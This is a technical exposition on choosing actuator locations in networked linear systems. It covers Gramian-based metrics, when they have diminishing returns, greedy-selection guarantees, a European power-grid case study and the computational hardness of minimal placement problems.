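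Without the logarithm, the determinant is supermodular, meaning that an actuator's gain never shrinks as the set grows. *Old and New on Strongly Subadditive/Superadditive Functions* (Niculescu, 2025) shows this for sums of matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Greedy selection picks the same actuators whether it uses the determinant or its logarithm, because both rank the enlarged sets in the same order. The choice changes only the scale used in the theorem to measure how well those actuators perform.

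Diminishing returns also save computation. An actuator's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now, so an algorithm can sort the candidates by their last known gains and recompute only the top candidate's gain. If the new gain is still at least as large as the others' old gains, that candidate is the best choice and the algorithm can skip the rest. Summers and colleagues recommend this method, which Michel Minoux introduced in 1978, and note that it can be orders of magnitude faster in practice.

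### The rank: overlapping directions

The rank of W_S is the number of independent directions that the actuators in S can reach. The range of a matrix is the set of vectors that it can produce, and for a Gramian these are the reachable states. The proof uses the formula

rank(W_S + W_a) = rank(W_S) + rank(W_a) − dim(range W_S ∩ range W_a),

where the last term is the number of dimensions that the two ranges share. Summers and colleagues and Cortesi and colleagues state it for any two square matrices, which is incorrect. If one matrix is the identity I and the other is −I, their sum is zero and has rank 0, but the formula gives n + n − n = n.

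The formula does hold for Gramians, because they have no negative eigenvalues. Suppose (P + Q)x = 0 for two such matrices. Then x'Px + x'Qx = 0, and since neither term can be negative, both are zero. For such matrices, x'Px = 0 implies Px = 0, so x is in the null space of both P and Q. The range of P + Q therefore consists of all sums of a vector from the range of P and one from the range of Q, and the usual rule for the dimension of a sum of two subspaces gives the formula.

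Subtracting rank(W_S) from both sides gives the marginal gain of a, rank(W_a) − dim(range W_S ∩ range W_a). The first term does not depend on S. Adding actuators to S never shrinks the range of W_S, so the overlap never shrinks and the gain never increases.

In the star network with one hub and two outer nodes, 2 and 3, an actuator at the hub gives a rank of 2, and adding one at node 3 raises it to 3. But if node 2 also has an actuator, the rank is already 3 and node 3 adds nothing, because the hub and node 2 can together reach node 3's direction, though neither can alone.

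With no baseline actuators, the log determinant starts at minus infinity, so rank is a useful first goal. Cortesi and colleagues select actuators in two stages, greedily by rank until the system is controllable and then by the log determinant. They break ties in rank by comparing the nonzero eigenvalues. They note that greedy selection by rank may use up the budget of k actuators without making the system controllable, even when another set of k would. The 1 − 1/e guarantee for the log determinant also covers only the second stage, because it compares the final set with the best additions to the actuators chosen in the first stage.

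Another option is the score ½ log det(I + W), which Dutta and colleagues use. The path argument works for it unchanged because I + W is always invertible.

### The worst-case metric: gains that grow

The two-node example showed that this metric is not submodular, but the reason is easier to see in a simpler case, with two unconnected nodes that each decay at rate 1/2 and a unit-strength actuator available at each. The actuators' Gramians are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), so either actuator alone scores 0, while both together give the identity matrix and score 1.

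Baseline actuators don't guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue has diminishing returns. If the baseline Gramian is the identity, the smallest eigenvalue starts at 1, stays at 1 after adding either actuator alone, and rises to 2 after adding both.

Summers and colleagues give a connected example with three nodes and an actuator available at each:

A = [[−8, 0, −2], [0, −2, −8], [7, 0, −3]].

Node 2 influences neither of the other nodes, so an actuator there alone leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 0. Adding one at node 3 makes the system controllable but raises the smallest eigenvalue by only 0.001. If nodes 1 and 2 already have actuators, adding one at node 3 raises it from about 0.024 to 0.057, a gain of 0.033, which is about 30 times as large. Existing actuators can also reduce the gain in the same system. Adding an actuator at node 3 raises the smallest eigenvalue by 0.037 when only node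 1 has one, but by 0.033 when nodes 1 and 2 both do.

The worst-case metric, the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue, rises only when the weakest direction improves. An actuator that helps only in other directions adds nothing until another actuator has improved the weakest one, so greedy selection can do very badly. Suppose two unconnected nodes decay at rates 1/2 and 2, and baseline actuators make the Gramian the identity. We can add two of three actuators, with columns (3, 0), (0, 6) and (0.1, 0.1). The first two are strong, but each acts on only one node, so neither raises the smallest eigenvalue by itself. The third acts weakly on both nodes and raises it by 0.0008, so greedy selection chooses it first. After the second choice, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 1.01, whereas the two strong actuators together would have raised it to 10. Greedy selection therefore achieves about a thousandth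 of the possible improvement, and weakening the third actuator can make this fraction arbitrarily small.

### Why concavity is not enough

A concave function of the Gramian W does not always give a submodular metric, even though such a function flattens out as its argument grows, which resembles diminishing returns. The smallest eigenvalue of W is concave because it is the minimum of x'Wx over all unit vectors x, and each x'Wx is linear in W. Cortesi and colleagues present their counterexample as a warning against assuming that concavity implies submodularity.

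The assumption is correct for functions of a single number. Niculescu shows that a continuous function f(x), for x ≥ 0, has diminishing increments exactly when it is concave. It can fail with two variables, as it does for √(x₁x₂). Adding (1/3, 1/3) raises this function by 0.333 from (0, 0), but by 0.345 from (1/3, 2/3). For a diagonal two-by-two Gramian with entries x₁ and x₂, the function is proportional to the area of the reachable ellipse. The area is therefore concave in W but not submodular, although its logarithm is submodular.

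Concavity limits the gain from repeated steps in the same direction, while submodularity limits the gain from a step in one direction, W_a, after a step in another, W_b. The two ideas coincide for positive numbers, which can grow in only one direction, but matrices can grow in many.

For a smooth metric, what matters is that its derivative shrinks in the matrix order as W grows. The derivative of log det W is W⁻¹, which does so. For the smallest eigenvalue, adding a small matrix H raises the metric by v'Hv, where v is a unit vector in the weakest direction. Strengthening that direction can make another one the weakest, and v'Hv can then jump from zero to a large value. (One remark in Niculescu's paper prints the inequality for log det the wrong way round, although a corollary in the same paper has it right.)

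Sagnol's *Approximation of a Maximum-Submodular-Coverage problem involving spectral functions* (2010) had already proved this in a more general form. The theorem covers metrics that apply a function f to each eigenvalue and sum the results. If the derivative f' reverses the matrix order, so that P ≼ Q implies f'(Q) ≼ f'(P), the metric is submodular for any sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The proof is the path argument with f' in place of the inverse.

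Sagnol's application was the design of experiments, where statisticians choose which measurements to make. Each experiment contributes an information matrix, and these matrices add up just as Gramians do. Sagnol described the submodularity of the rank and the log determinant as "classic", and cited 1989 work on the determinant by Robertazzi and Schwartz. The mathematics therefore predates the papers on actuators, whose main contribution was to recognise that it applies to controllability.

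The theorem also provides metrics between the trace and the rank. For any p between 0 and 1, the sum of λ^p over the eigenvalues is submodular. It equals the trace when p = 1 and approaches the rank as p goes to 0. With p = 1/2, it is the sum of the half-axis lengths of the reachable ellipsoid. In the two-node example, an actuator at node 2 adds 0.71 to this sum when chosen first and 0.42 when chosen after node 1. Unlike the log determinant, this metric is finite for every set, so it needs no baseline actuators. But it can be positive even when some directions are unreachable, so a good score doesn't guarantee controllability.

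*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) states the converse, that if a metric of this form is submodular for every possible collection, then f' must reverse the matrix order. The paper works with blocks cut from a matrix of similarities between data points, but each block has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a sum of terms b_i b_i', which is the Gramian of a set of actuators on unconnected nodes that decay at rate 1/2. The converse therefore also holds for actuator placement when the metric stays finite at zero eigenvalues. A metric that fails the condition may still have diminishing returns in a particular network, but it won't have them in every network.

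### Steering only the outcomes that matter

The matrix C can do more than select target nodes. Each of its rows can define an outcome such as the total output of a region or the difference between two nodes. The Gramian of the outcomes, CWC', is still a sum of one matrix per actuator:

CW_S C' = sum of CW_i C' over all i in S.

None of these matrices has negative eigenvalues, so the path argument applies to them. Summers and colleagues conclude that log det(CWC') is submodular and monotone, as long as no row of C is a linear combination of the others. The baseline actuators then only need to make every combination of outcomes reachable, which can take far fewer actuators than full controllability requires.

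Summers and colleagues suggest a diagonal C as a simple way to weight each state separately. This works for the trace but does not change a ranking by log-determinant. If C is square and invertible, det(CWC') = (det C)² det W, so the weights add the same constant to every set's score. C can change the ranking only if it leaves out some directions.

Placement is easy when there is a single outcome, because CWC' is then one number, to which each actuator adds a fixed amount CW_iC'. The trace, determinant and smallest eigenvalue of CWC' all equal that number, and the energy needed to move the outcome by one unit is its reciprocal. Choosing the k actuators with the largest contributions is therefore optimal for all these metrics. The best placement can depend on the metric, and on interactions between actuators, only when there are at least two outcomes to steer independently.

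### Scoring individual nodes

Network scientists often want to rank nodes by importance without first fixing a budget. Such a ranking is called a centrality measure, and the simplest one counts each node's links. Summers and colleagues proposed three centralities based on control, each of which scores node i by the Gramian W_i of a single actuator there:

- average controllability centrality, tr(W_i);
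- average control energy centrality, −tr(W_i†), where W_i† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero;
- volumetric control energy centrality, the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues.

The energy and volume centralities leave out zero eigenvalues because a single actuator rarely makes a whole network controllable, and most nodes would otherwise score minus infinity. As a result, the scores of different nodes cover different numbers of directions. Reaching one more direction always lowers the energy centrality, because it adds the reciprocal of another eigenvalue to the total energy. It also lowers the volume centrality if the new eigenvalue is below 1.

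*Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems* (Sato and Terasaki, 2022) uses a ten-node network to show how ranking nodes by centrality can mislead. Three nodes that influence no others tied for first in energy centrality, and a node that influences only one other came first in volume centrality. Node 7, from which an input can control nine dimensions, came last in both.

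Sato and Terasaki instead put an input at every node and divide a fixed total of squared input strength among the nodes. Each node's score is its share, p_i, in the division that maximises the log determinant of the combined Gramian, or in the one that minimises average energy. For a stable system, each of these two optimisation problems has exactly one solution.

| Score | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
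| Average controllability centrality | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average control energy centrality | −12 | −2 |
| Volumetric control energy centrality | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Share that maximises the log determinant | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Share that minimises average energy | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The energy and volume centralities rank node 2 first, although an actuator there can't move node 1. Both sets of shares favour node 1 because they account for what each node adds to the rest.

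Summers and colleagues describe greedy selection as choosing the most central node at each step, given the nodes already chosen. Except with the trace, the centralities change after every choice, so taking the top k nodes from a fixed list differs from greedy selection and has no comparable guarantee.

All these scores also depend on an estimate of A. Yamada and Sato (2026), in *Robustness of controllability scores for stable linear network systems*, proved that the shares change by at most a constant times the total change in the entries of A, provided the system remains stable. So if two nodes' shares differ by enough, small errors in A won't change which is larger. The constant and the effect of each link both depend on the network. When Yamada and Sato weakened the same link in the same network under two models of the nodes' own dynamics, some nodes' shares rose under one model and fell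 under the other.

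## 2014: greedy placement tried on random systems and the European power grid

The 1 − 1/e guarantee covers the worst case, and greedy selection may do better on ordinary problems. Summers and colleagues tested it on random systems small enough to check every possible set of actuators, and then on a model of the European power grid, which has too many possible sets to check them all.

### Random systems

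Each random system had 25 states, any seven of which could receive actuators. A standard Matlab routine generated the matrix A with random stable eigenvalues. There are 480,700 ways to choose seven states from 25, few enough to compute the log determinant for each.

In the system they describe in detail, greedy selection reached about 99 percent of the best log determinant and beat 99.93 percent of all sets, so roughly 340 sets did at least as well. They repeated the test on 500 random systems, and greedy selection always beat more than 99.5 percent of the sets.

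The rankings are more informative than the 99 percent because a change of units adds a constant to every log determinant, which changes the ratio of two scores but not their order. For a test of the same design, Cortesi and colleagues report the same 99.93 percent ranking but put the greedy score at 98 percent of the best. They also found that the greedy set could reach only 68.1 percent of the volume that the best set could, which corresponds to a gap of 0.77 between the log determinants. The loss looks large partly because volume depends on the product of lengths in 25 directions. Spread evenly, it would shorten each half-axis of the reachable ellipsoid by only 1.5 percent.

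Summers and colleagues point out that every set of seven scored above 63 percent of the optimum, so even the worst choice would have met the theorem's guarantee. The theorem therefore does not explain why greedy selection did so well. The systems were random matrices without the structure of any real network, and greedy selection may do less well on sparse networks.

### Large and small eigenvalues

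Summers and colleagues then compared four metrics on 10,000 random systems of the same size. They ran greedy selection with each metric and averaged the eigenvalues of the resulting Gramians.

Maximising the trace made the Gramian's few largest eigenvalues very large and left the small ones smaller than the other metrics did. The log determinant and the average energy led to similar Gramians, whose largest eigenvalues were smaller and whose smallest were larger than with the trace. Greedy selection therefore worked about as well with average energy as with the log determinant here, even though the published proof that average energy has diminishing returns was wrong.

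When greedy selection maximised the smallest eigenvalue, the worst-case metric, that eigenvalue was slightly lower on average than when greedy selection minimised average energy. Summers and colleagues suggest this may be because the worst-case metric is not submodular. Average energy also depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalues, but it improves whenever moving the state in any direction takes less energy, so it can be a better guide for the early choices.

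### Ten links for the European grid

The grid model has 74 buses, the points where generators, loads and transmission lines connect. Each bus has one generator with two state variables, its rotor angle and its frequency, so the model has 148 states. The candidate actuators are high-voltage direct-current links, which carry power between two buses and inject a controllable current at each end. Operators can use these currents to damp frequency oscillations and keep generators in step. A link can join any two buses, so there are 2,701 candidates and about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.

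Each link has three independent inputs, so it adds three columns to B instead of one. The theorems still apply, because the link's Gramian is the sum of the Gramians of its three columns. But the Gramians of different links can be summed only if the links share the same A, and each new link changes the linearised A slightly. Cortesi and colleagues found that the A matrices differed by less than 1 percent, and used one of them for every link.

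With the trace metric, ranking the links individually gives the exact best ten. The top three are fairly long and connect opposite corners of the grid, where they act on slowly decaying oscillations between generators. The next group clusters in the southeast, where the grid has few connections. The trace does not account for overlap between links, so it does not penalize clustering.

For the log determinant, Summers and colleagues used the two-stage method, which handles rank first. The chosen links are generally longer and more evenly spread, and no two share a bus. A second link in the same area would mostly move the system in directions that the first could already move it with little energy.

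The clustering depends on which states are counted as well as on the metric. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* also includes a trace placement based only on the generators' frequencies, not their rotor angles, and its ten links are spread more evenly too.

Since nobody can check every set of links, the study doesn't show how close the log-determinant placement is to the best one. Summers and colleagues present the placement as an illustration, not a plan for the grid. The model is linearised around one operating point, a midday snapshot, and a large disturbance could push the real grid far from it. They would have preferred a nonlinear model, but controllability metrics are very hard to compute even for small nonlinear systems. They also left out politics, geography and cost. Under a budget of ten links, a short link counts the same as one across the continent,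 which favours long links.

### A guarantee that starts at minus infinity

The guarantee limits how much of the possible improvement greedy selection can miss:

f(best) − f(greedy) ≤ [f(best) − f(start)]/e.

With no actuators, W is zero and log det W is minus infinity. The permitted shortfall is then infinite, so every set satisfies the inequality. *Attention and Anticipation in Fast Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2016), which uses a log determinant to choose what a robot should track with its camera, gives the guarantee as f(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) f(best) + f(start)/e. The last term is easy to overlook because many textbook versions assume that f(start) is zero, including the one in *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025).

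Baseline actuators that make the system controllable give the metric a finite starting value, but the guarantee then covers only the actuators added later. In *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014) objected that any waste in the baseline carries over to the final set. They instead added a small multiple of the identity to the Gramian and used log det(W + εI), which is submodular and finite for every actuator set, including the empty one.

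The guarantee is still weak when ε is small, because the starting value is n log ε, which is about −460 with 25 states and ε = 10⁻⁸. If the best set scores 0, greedy selection is guaranteed a score of only about −169, whereas the actual gap in the random test was 0.77. Saito, Nonomura and colleagues (2019), in *Determinant-based Fast Greedy Sensor Selection Algorithm*, wrote the same bound for the determinant itself and found that it contains a factor that goes to zero with ε.

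A larger ε strengthens the guarantee but can change which actuators greedy selection chooses. Suppose the budget is one actuator in the connected two-node example with the stronger actuator at node 2, whose Gramian has 0 and 2 on the diagonal. The determinant of W + εI is 1/16 + 0.75ε + ε² for node 1 and 2ε + ε² for node 2, so greedy selection picks node 1 if ε is below 0.05 and node 2 if ε is above 0.05. Node 2 has no influence on node 1, so picking it leaves the system uncontrollable. Greedy selection also picks node 2 under the score ½ log det(I + W), which amounts to setting ε = 1.

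Baseline actuators with a Gramian of 0.1 times the identity would lead to the same choice, which would then be sensible because those actuators can already move node 1. The term εI, however, represents inputs that don't exist. According to *Actuator Placement under Structural Controllability using Forward and Reverse Greedy Algorithms* (2019), a guarantee for the modified metric may not hold for the true one when ε is large. The paper gives an algorithm that finds an ε for which the true cost of the chosen set exceeds the modified cost by less than a preset percentage.

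If ε is very small, every unreachable direction lowers the score by log(1/ε), which outweighs everything else. Greedy selection then maximises the rank first and breaks ties by the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, much as the two-stage method of Cortesi and colleagues does. Kazma and Taha (2026), in *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control*, saw this effect in sensor placement, which has the same mathematics. They chose ten sensors in random networks of 200 nodes with ε = 10⁻⁸, and the sensors never covered more than 77 directions. At least 123 directions were therefore left uncovered, and each contributed −18.4 to the score, so the score depended mostly on how many there were.

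The first two steps of the 1 − 1/e proof give a bound that doesn't depend on the starting value. If S is a controllable set of k actuators, no other set of k can exceed f(S) by more than the sum of the k largest remaining gains Δ(a | S). In the original two-node example, an actuator at node 1 scores −2.77 and the only remaining gain is 1.61, so no single actuator can score above −1.16. This bound is loose but finite. Computing the bound for the grid would take 2,691 more evaluations.

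### What the computation costs

Before selection begins, the designer solves one Lyapunov equation per candidate site. The equations are independent, so the designer can split the work among many computers. Summers and colleagues recommend a method by Jing-Rebecca Li and Jacob White that exploits the sparsity of A and the fact that each actuator adds only one column to B.

The repeated scoring usually takes more computation. Computing the determinant of an n-by-n matrix takes on the order of n³ steps. If every node is a candidate and greedy selection may choose up to n of them, Tzoumas and colleagues calculate that the total is on the order of n⁵ steps. Doubling the number of nodes then multiplies the number of steps by 32.

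Low-rank updates make each evaluation cheaper. Suppose W_a = UU', where U has only r columns. Then

det(W + W_a) = det W × det(I + U'W⁻¹U),

and the last determinant is only r-by-r. After each choice, a similar formula updates W⁻¹ without inverting the new matrix from scratch. Saito and colleagues used updates of this kind in an algorithm that chose sensor positions from more than ten thousand candidates for measuring sea-surface temperature. It took a few seconds, compared with several hours for other methods.

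A single actuator's Gramian rarely has exactly low rank, but Summers and colleagues note that in large networks it is often close. A low-rank approximation drops the smallest eigenvalues, which barely changes the trace but can distort the log determinant if no other actuator covers the dropped directions.

Minoux's lazy evaluation computes fewer gains by using old ones as upper limits. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) reports that it made a related greedy algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems. But *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (2022) notes that lazy evaluation does not improve the worst case, since every old gain may be too high.

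The number of choices also limits how much lazy evaluation can help, because the first round has to score every candidate. *Scaling Submodular Optimization Approaches for Control Applications in Networked Systems* (2018) puts the number of evaluations between the order of n and the order of nk for n candidates and k choices, so placing ten links on the grid lazily can reduce the evaluations by at most a factor of about ten.

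Another method, stochastic greedy selection, scores only a random sample of the candidates in each round. Alexanderian gives the sample size as (n/k) log(1/δ), where δ is the reduction in the 1 − 1/e guarantee that the designer will accept. The reduced guarantee holds on average over the random samples. The methods compare as follows for the grid, with each guarantee given as a share of the best possible gain over a baseline that already makes the system controllable.

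| Method | Sets scored | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Check every set | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 100% |
| Greedy | 26,965 | 65% |
| Lazy greedy | 2,710 to 26,965 | 65% |
| Stochastic greedy, δ = 0.1 | 6,220 | 53% on average |

Lazy evaluation relies on diminishing returns to match the result of ordinary greedy selection. With the worst-case metric, a candidate's gain can grow after the algorithm selects others, so an old gain is no longer an upper limit and the algorithm may skip the best candidate. A designer using that metric has to recompute every gain in every round.

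## 2014 to 2019: how hard the exact placement problems are

The 1 − 1/e guarantee applies when the number of actuators is fixed. The reverse problem is to find the fewest actuators that meet a requirement. That requirement can be controllability, a bound on energy or on the volume of reachable states, or only the ability to move the system from one given state to another. The last requirement is the weakest, but finding the fewest actuators that meet it is by far the hardest of these problems.

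### Controllability as a hitting-set problem

Olshevsky (2013), in *Minimal Controllability Problems*, asked how few nodes need actuators to make a system controllable when any node can have one. The answer depends on the left eigenvectors of A, which are the vectors v with v'A = λv' for some number λ. Multiplying the state equation by v' gives

d(v'x)/dt = λ(v'x) + v'Bu.

Nothing in the network except the inputs affects the weighted sum v'x. If v'B = 0, the inputs can't affect it either, and the system is uncontrollable. Conversely, if v'B is nonzero for every left eigenvector v, the system is controllable by the Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, a standard result in control theory.

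Suppose the eigenvalues of A are all different, so that A has n left eigenvectors, up to rescaling. A set of nodes then makes the system controllable exactly when each left eigenvector has a nonzero entry at one or more of the chosen nodes. Finding the smallest such set is a case of the hitting-set problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest elements that include at least one from each set in a given collection.

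Take the three-node system

A = [[−2, 0.5, −0.5], [1, −1.5, 0.5], [−1, −0.5, −2.5]].

Its left eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with eigenvalues −1, −2 and −3. The sets to hit are therefore {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No node belongs to all three, so one actuator is not enough, but any two nodes hit every set. With an actuator only at node 3, for instance, x₁ + x₂ decays as exp(−t) whatever the input.

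Every entry of this matrix is nonzero, so one actuator would be enough for almost any other values of the entries, by Lin's structural test. Pequito, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem*, also give an example in which the structural answer is wrong even though all the eigenvalues differ. They describe a general belief that this cannot happen.

The two actuators don't need separate signals. One signal that feeds nodes 1 and 2 with equal strength controls the system, but if the strengths are equal and opposite, the signal cancels out of x₁ + x₂ and control fails. Olshevsky proved that when the eigenvalues differ, randomly chosen strengths work with probability 1, so the smallest number of nodes is the same for one signal as for many. The number of driver nodes is a different quantity because it counts signals, not the nodes they feed.

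Hitting set is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions computers can quickly check. Placement needs its own proof of hardness, because the eigenvectors of a matrix must be linearly independent, and the hitting-set problems they produce could all be easy. Olshevsky proved it by turning any collection of p sets over m elements into a network of m + p + 1 nodes. The minimum number of actuators needed to control this network is exactly one more than the size of the smallest hitting set. So, for some constant c > 0, even coming within a factor of c log n of the minimum is NP-hard, including when A is symmetric. Feige's limit for coverage with a fixed budget is also a result about the hardness of approximation.

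Greedy selection on rank matches this limit up to a constant factor. When the eigenvalues are distinct, the rank is the number of eigenvectors that the chosen nodes touch. If some k nodes touch all n eigenvectors, each greedy pick touches at least 1/k of those still untouched, as in the proof of the 1 − 1/e theorem. After t picks, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t eigenvectors remain untouched. With 100 nodes and k = 5, this bound falls below one after 21 picks, so greedy selection uses at most 21 actuators where five would be enough.

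Greedy selection did much better than that in Olshevsky's tests on 10,000 random directed networks with up to 100 nodes. The largest networks had about nine outgoing links per node. Greedy selection needed one node in 9,990 of the networks and two in the other ten. Olshevsky had first discarded every network with two eigenvalues within 0.01 of each other, which removed hard cases such as nodes with nearly equal decay rates. A node counts as touching an eigenvector however small its nonzero entry is, so controlling some of these networks from a single node may take enormous energy.

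### The fewest actuators for a given volume

Tzoumas and colleagues added a requirement on control energy. They sought the fewest actuators for which log det(W⁻¹) ≤ E, a bound that guarantees a minimum volume of states reachable with one unit of energy. When E is very large, only controllability matters, so the problem includes Olshevsky's as a special case and is also NP-hard.

Their algorithm adds actuators greedily under the score log det(W + εI), after rescaling W, until the score reaches the required level. It then repeats the process with different values of ε to find one small enough for the result to hold approximately for the true metric. They report that it uses at most on the order of log n times the minimum number of actuators, under three conditions:

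- E grows no faster than a power of n.
- The largest eigenvalue of W with every actuator in use grows no faster than n to the power n^c, for some constant c.
- The gap between the required level and the level with every actuator in use shrinks no faster than 1/n^c.

The chosen set may also miss the required level by a margin that the designer sets as a fraction c of E + n log(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W with every actuator in use. The margin can be substantial in a large network. With n = 100, λ = 50, E = 0 and c = 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the reachable volume may be only a tenth of what the designer asked for.

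The derivation has a gap. It uses a formula by Laurence Wolsey that applies when the target is the score of all the actuators together, and the formula can fail for a lower target. Suppose a designer wants to cover any 30 of 60 plots of land. Two sensors cover 15 plots each, with no overlap, so together they meet the target. Four others split the same 30 plots into groups of 16, 8, 4 and 2, with half of each group coming from each of the first two sensors' plots. Each of the remaining 30 plots has its own sensor. Greedy selection picks the four sensors that cover the groups, which is twice the minimum number, but by the formula it should pick at most 1.63 times the minimum.

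The order of log n still holds if we measure the gap to the target instead. If k actuators can reach the target, each greedy pick again closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. Greedy selection therefore comes within η of the target after about k ln(g/η) picks, where g is the initial gap. If g is 400, getting within 1 takes at most about 6k actuators, and getting within 0.01 takes at most about 10.6k. A shortfall of 1 in the log determinant means 39 percent less volume, and a shortfall of 0.01 means 0.5 percent less.

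### Why one destination is harder than all of them

A designer may need far less than full controllability. In *Minimal Reachability Problems*, Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2015) consider a star in which the hub responds to n outer nodes. One actuator at the hub is enough to move the hub, but controlling the whole star takes n actuators, one at each outer node. They define the minimal reachability problem as finding the fewest actuators that allow a given state transfer, and prove that it is NP-hard.

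They also proposed a greedy algorithm that tries to reduce the squared distance between the target and the nearest reachable state. Its guarantee depended on a published lemma that this distance has diminishing returns. *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017), whose authors include the same three researchers, showed that the lemma is false and withdrew the guarantee.

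Their counterexample, stated as an actuator problem, has three unconnected nodes that all decay at rate 1/2, so the reachable states are the combinations of the chosen actuators' columns. The three columns are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the target is (−1, 1, 1). With only the first actuator, the squared distance from the reachable states to the target is 3, and adding the third leaves it at 3. With the first two, the squared distance is 1, and adding the third reduces it to 0.

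For controllability, a node acts on the same eigenvectors regardless of which other nodes are chosen, so rank can measure how much each node contributes. To reach a single target, the chosen actuators must combine to produce one particular vector, and an actuator may contribute nothing until the right other actuators are in place. Statisticians face the same difficulty in variable selection, where they look for the fewest columns of a matrix U that combine to give a vector z.

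Jadbabaie and colleagues turned variable selection into a placement problem with a two-layer network. An actuator in the second layer pushes the first layer along one column of U, repeated in d stacked copies. An actuator in the first layer moves only one entry of one copy. With fewer than d actuators, at least one copy has no first-layer actuator, so the columns of U alone must produce the target there. A good method for minimal reachability would therefore also work well for variable selection.

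Dean Foster, Howard Karloff and Justin Thaler had already proved that variable selection is very hard to approximate. As a result, for any δ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of actuators within a factor of

2^(Ω(log^(1−δ) n))

of the minimum, where Ω hides a constant. The result assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in time n^((log n)^c) for a constant c, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It holds even if the system starts at rest, every node can have an actuator and the final state may miss the target by a certain amount.

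If δ were 0 and the hidden constant 1, the factor would be n, which a designer can always achieve by putting an actuator at every node. With δ = 0.1 and the same constant, the factor is about 29,000 for a network of 2²⁰ nodes, about a million. For the same network, the logarithm that limits the controllability problem is 20, or 14 with natural logarithms.

Jadbabaie and colleagues explicitly left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a factor of √n, or n^c for some other c below 1. A factor of √n is smaller than n, but for large n it is larger than any factor that the theorem excludes. Ballotta and colleagues' conclusion in their survey, that even the slightest improvement on actuating every node is intractable, is therefore too strong.

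Finding the smallest set is hard. Checking whether a given set allows the transfer takes only ordinary linear algebra, and any set that makes the system controllable allows it. But such a set can be n times larger than necessary, as in the star.

### The energy of a given transfer

In *Minimal Actuator Placement with Optimal Control Constraints*, Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2015) required full controllability and also limited the energy of one transfer. They claimed that the energy v'W⁻¹v for a fixed target v is supermodular, so each added actuator saves less energy as the set grows. From this they derived an approximation factor of order log n for greedy selection.

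They illustrated the method on a chain of five nodes, each decaying at rate 1 and feeding the next. A chain is controllable only if its first node has an actuator. The table gives the energy needed to reach two targets of unit length in one unit of time.

| Nodes with actuators | Target: all five nodes raised equally | Target: node 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,248,600 | 15,425,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 20,860 | 58,675 |
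| 1 and 3 | 159.9 | 401.8 |
| 1 and 4 | 159.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 and 5 | 21,086 | 274,450 |

The algorithm chose nodes 1 and 4 for both targets, the best pair in each case. When the target involves only node 4, the actuator at node 1 carries no signal and serves only to keep the system controllable.

Despite this success, the claim about supermodularity is false. The proof assumes that if P ≼ Q for matrices with no negative eigenvalues, then P² ≼ Q². In work on average energy, Olshevsky showed that this step fails, and a chain of three nodes refutes the claim for a single transfer. Suppose each node decays at rate 1 and feeds the next with strength 1, and the target is (0, 1, 1) over an infinite horizon. With an actuator at node 1, the energy is 8, and adding one at node 3 leaves it at 8. With actuators at nodes 1 and 2, the energy is 2.48, and adding one at node 3 reduces it to 1.83. The actuator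 at node 2 therefore increases the saving from node 3 from 0 to 0.65.

This happens because the lowest-energy input from node 1 already brings node 3 to its target along with node 2, so adding an actuator at node 3 saves no energy. An actuator at node 2 makes it possible to reach the targets with less energy, and once it is in use, also actuating node 3 directly saves more.

The original paper replaces the energy with a version, perturbed by ε, that is finite for every actuator set. For controllable sets, this version approaches the true energy as ε goes to zero, so the same chain is a counterexample to the claim when ε is small. The guarantee of order log n for this problem therefore has no valid proof, although greedy selection may still work well in practice. The problem is still NP-hard, because only controllability matters when the energy limit is loose enough.

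### Surviving the loss of actuators

Losing any actuator from a smallest set makes the system uncontrollable. Pequito and colleagues looked for the smallest set that keeps the system controllable after any s actuators fail from wear or attack. If all the eigenvalues are different, at least s + 1 actuators must touch each left eigenvector, so that at least one remains after any s fail. This is the set multicover problem, in which each element must be covered a given number of times. It is NP-hard, but greedy selection again finds a set whose size is within a factor of order log n of the smallest.

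In the three-eigenvector example, two actuators are enough if none can fail. Three actuators, one at each node, are enough to survive one failure, while duplicating the original two would take four. To survive two failures, at least three actuators must touch each eigenvector. Each actuator touches two of the three eigenvectors, so this takes at least five actuators, and five are enough with two at node 1, two at node 2 and one at node 3.

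The method requires the left eigenvectors, which computers calculate only approximately. A rounding error can turn a zero entry into a small nonzero one, so that an actuator appears to influence a mode that it can't.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Olshevsky, like Pequito and colleagues, let the designer put an actuator at any node. But engineers often have to choose from existing devices, each of which may act on several nodes. Ballotta and Joseph (2026), in *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, solved this version for a fixed matrix B, including systems with repeated eigenvalues.

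If g independent left eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, controlling the system requires at least g actuators that act in independent directions. For example, two unconnected nodes with the same decay rate have g = 2. Actuators with columns (1, 1) and (2, 2) each act on both nodes, but together they can only move the nodes by equal amounts. Replacing one of them with (1, 0) makes the system controllable.

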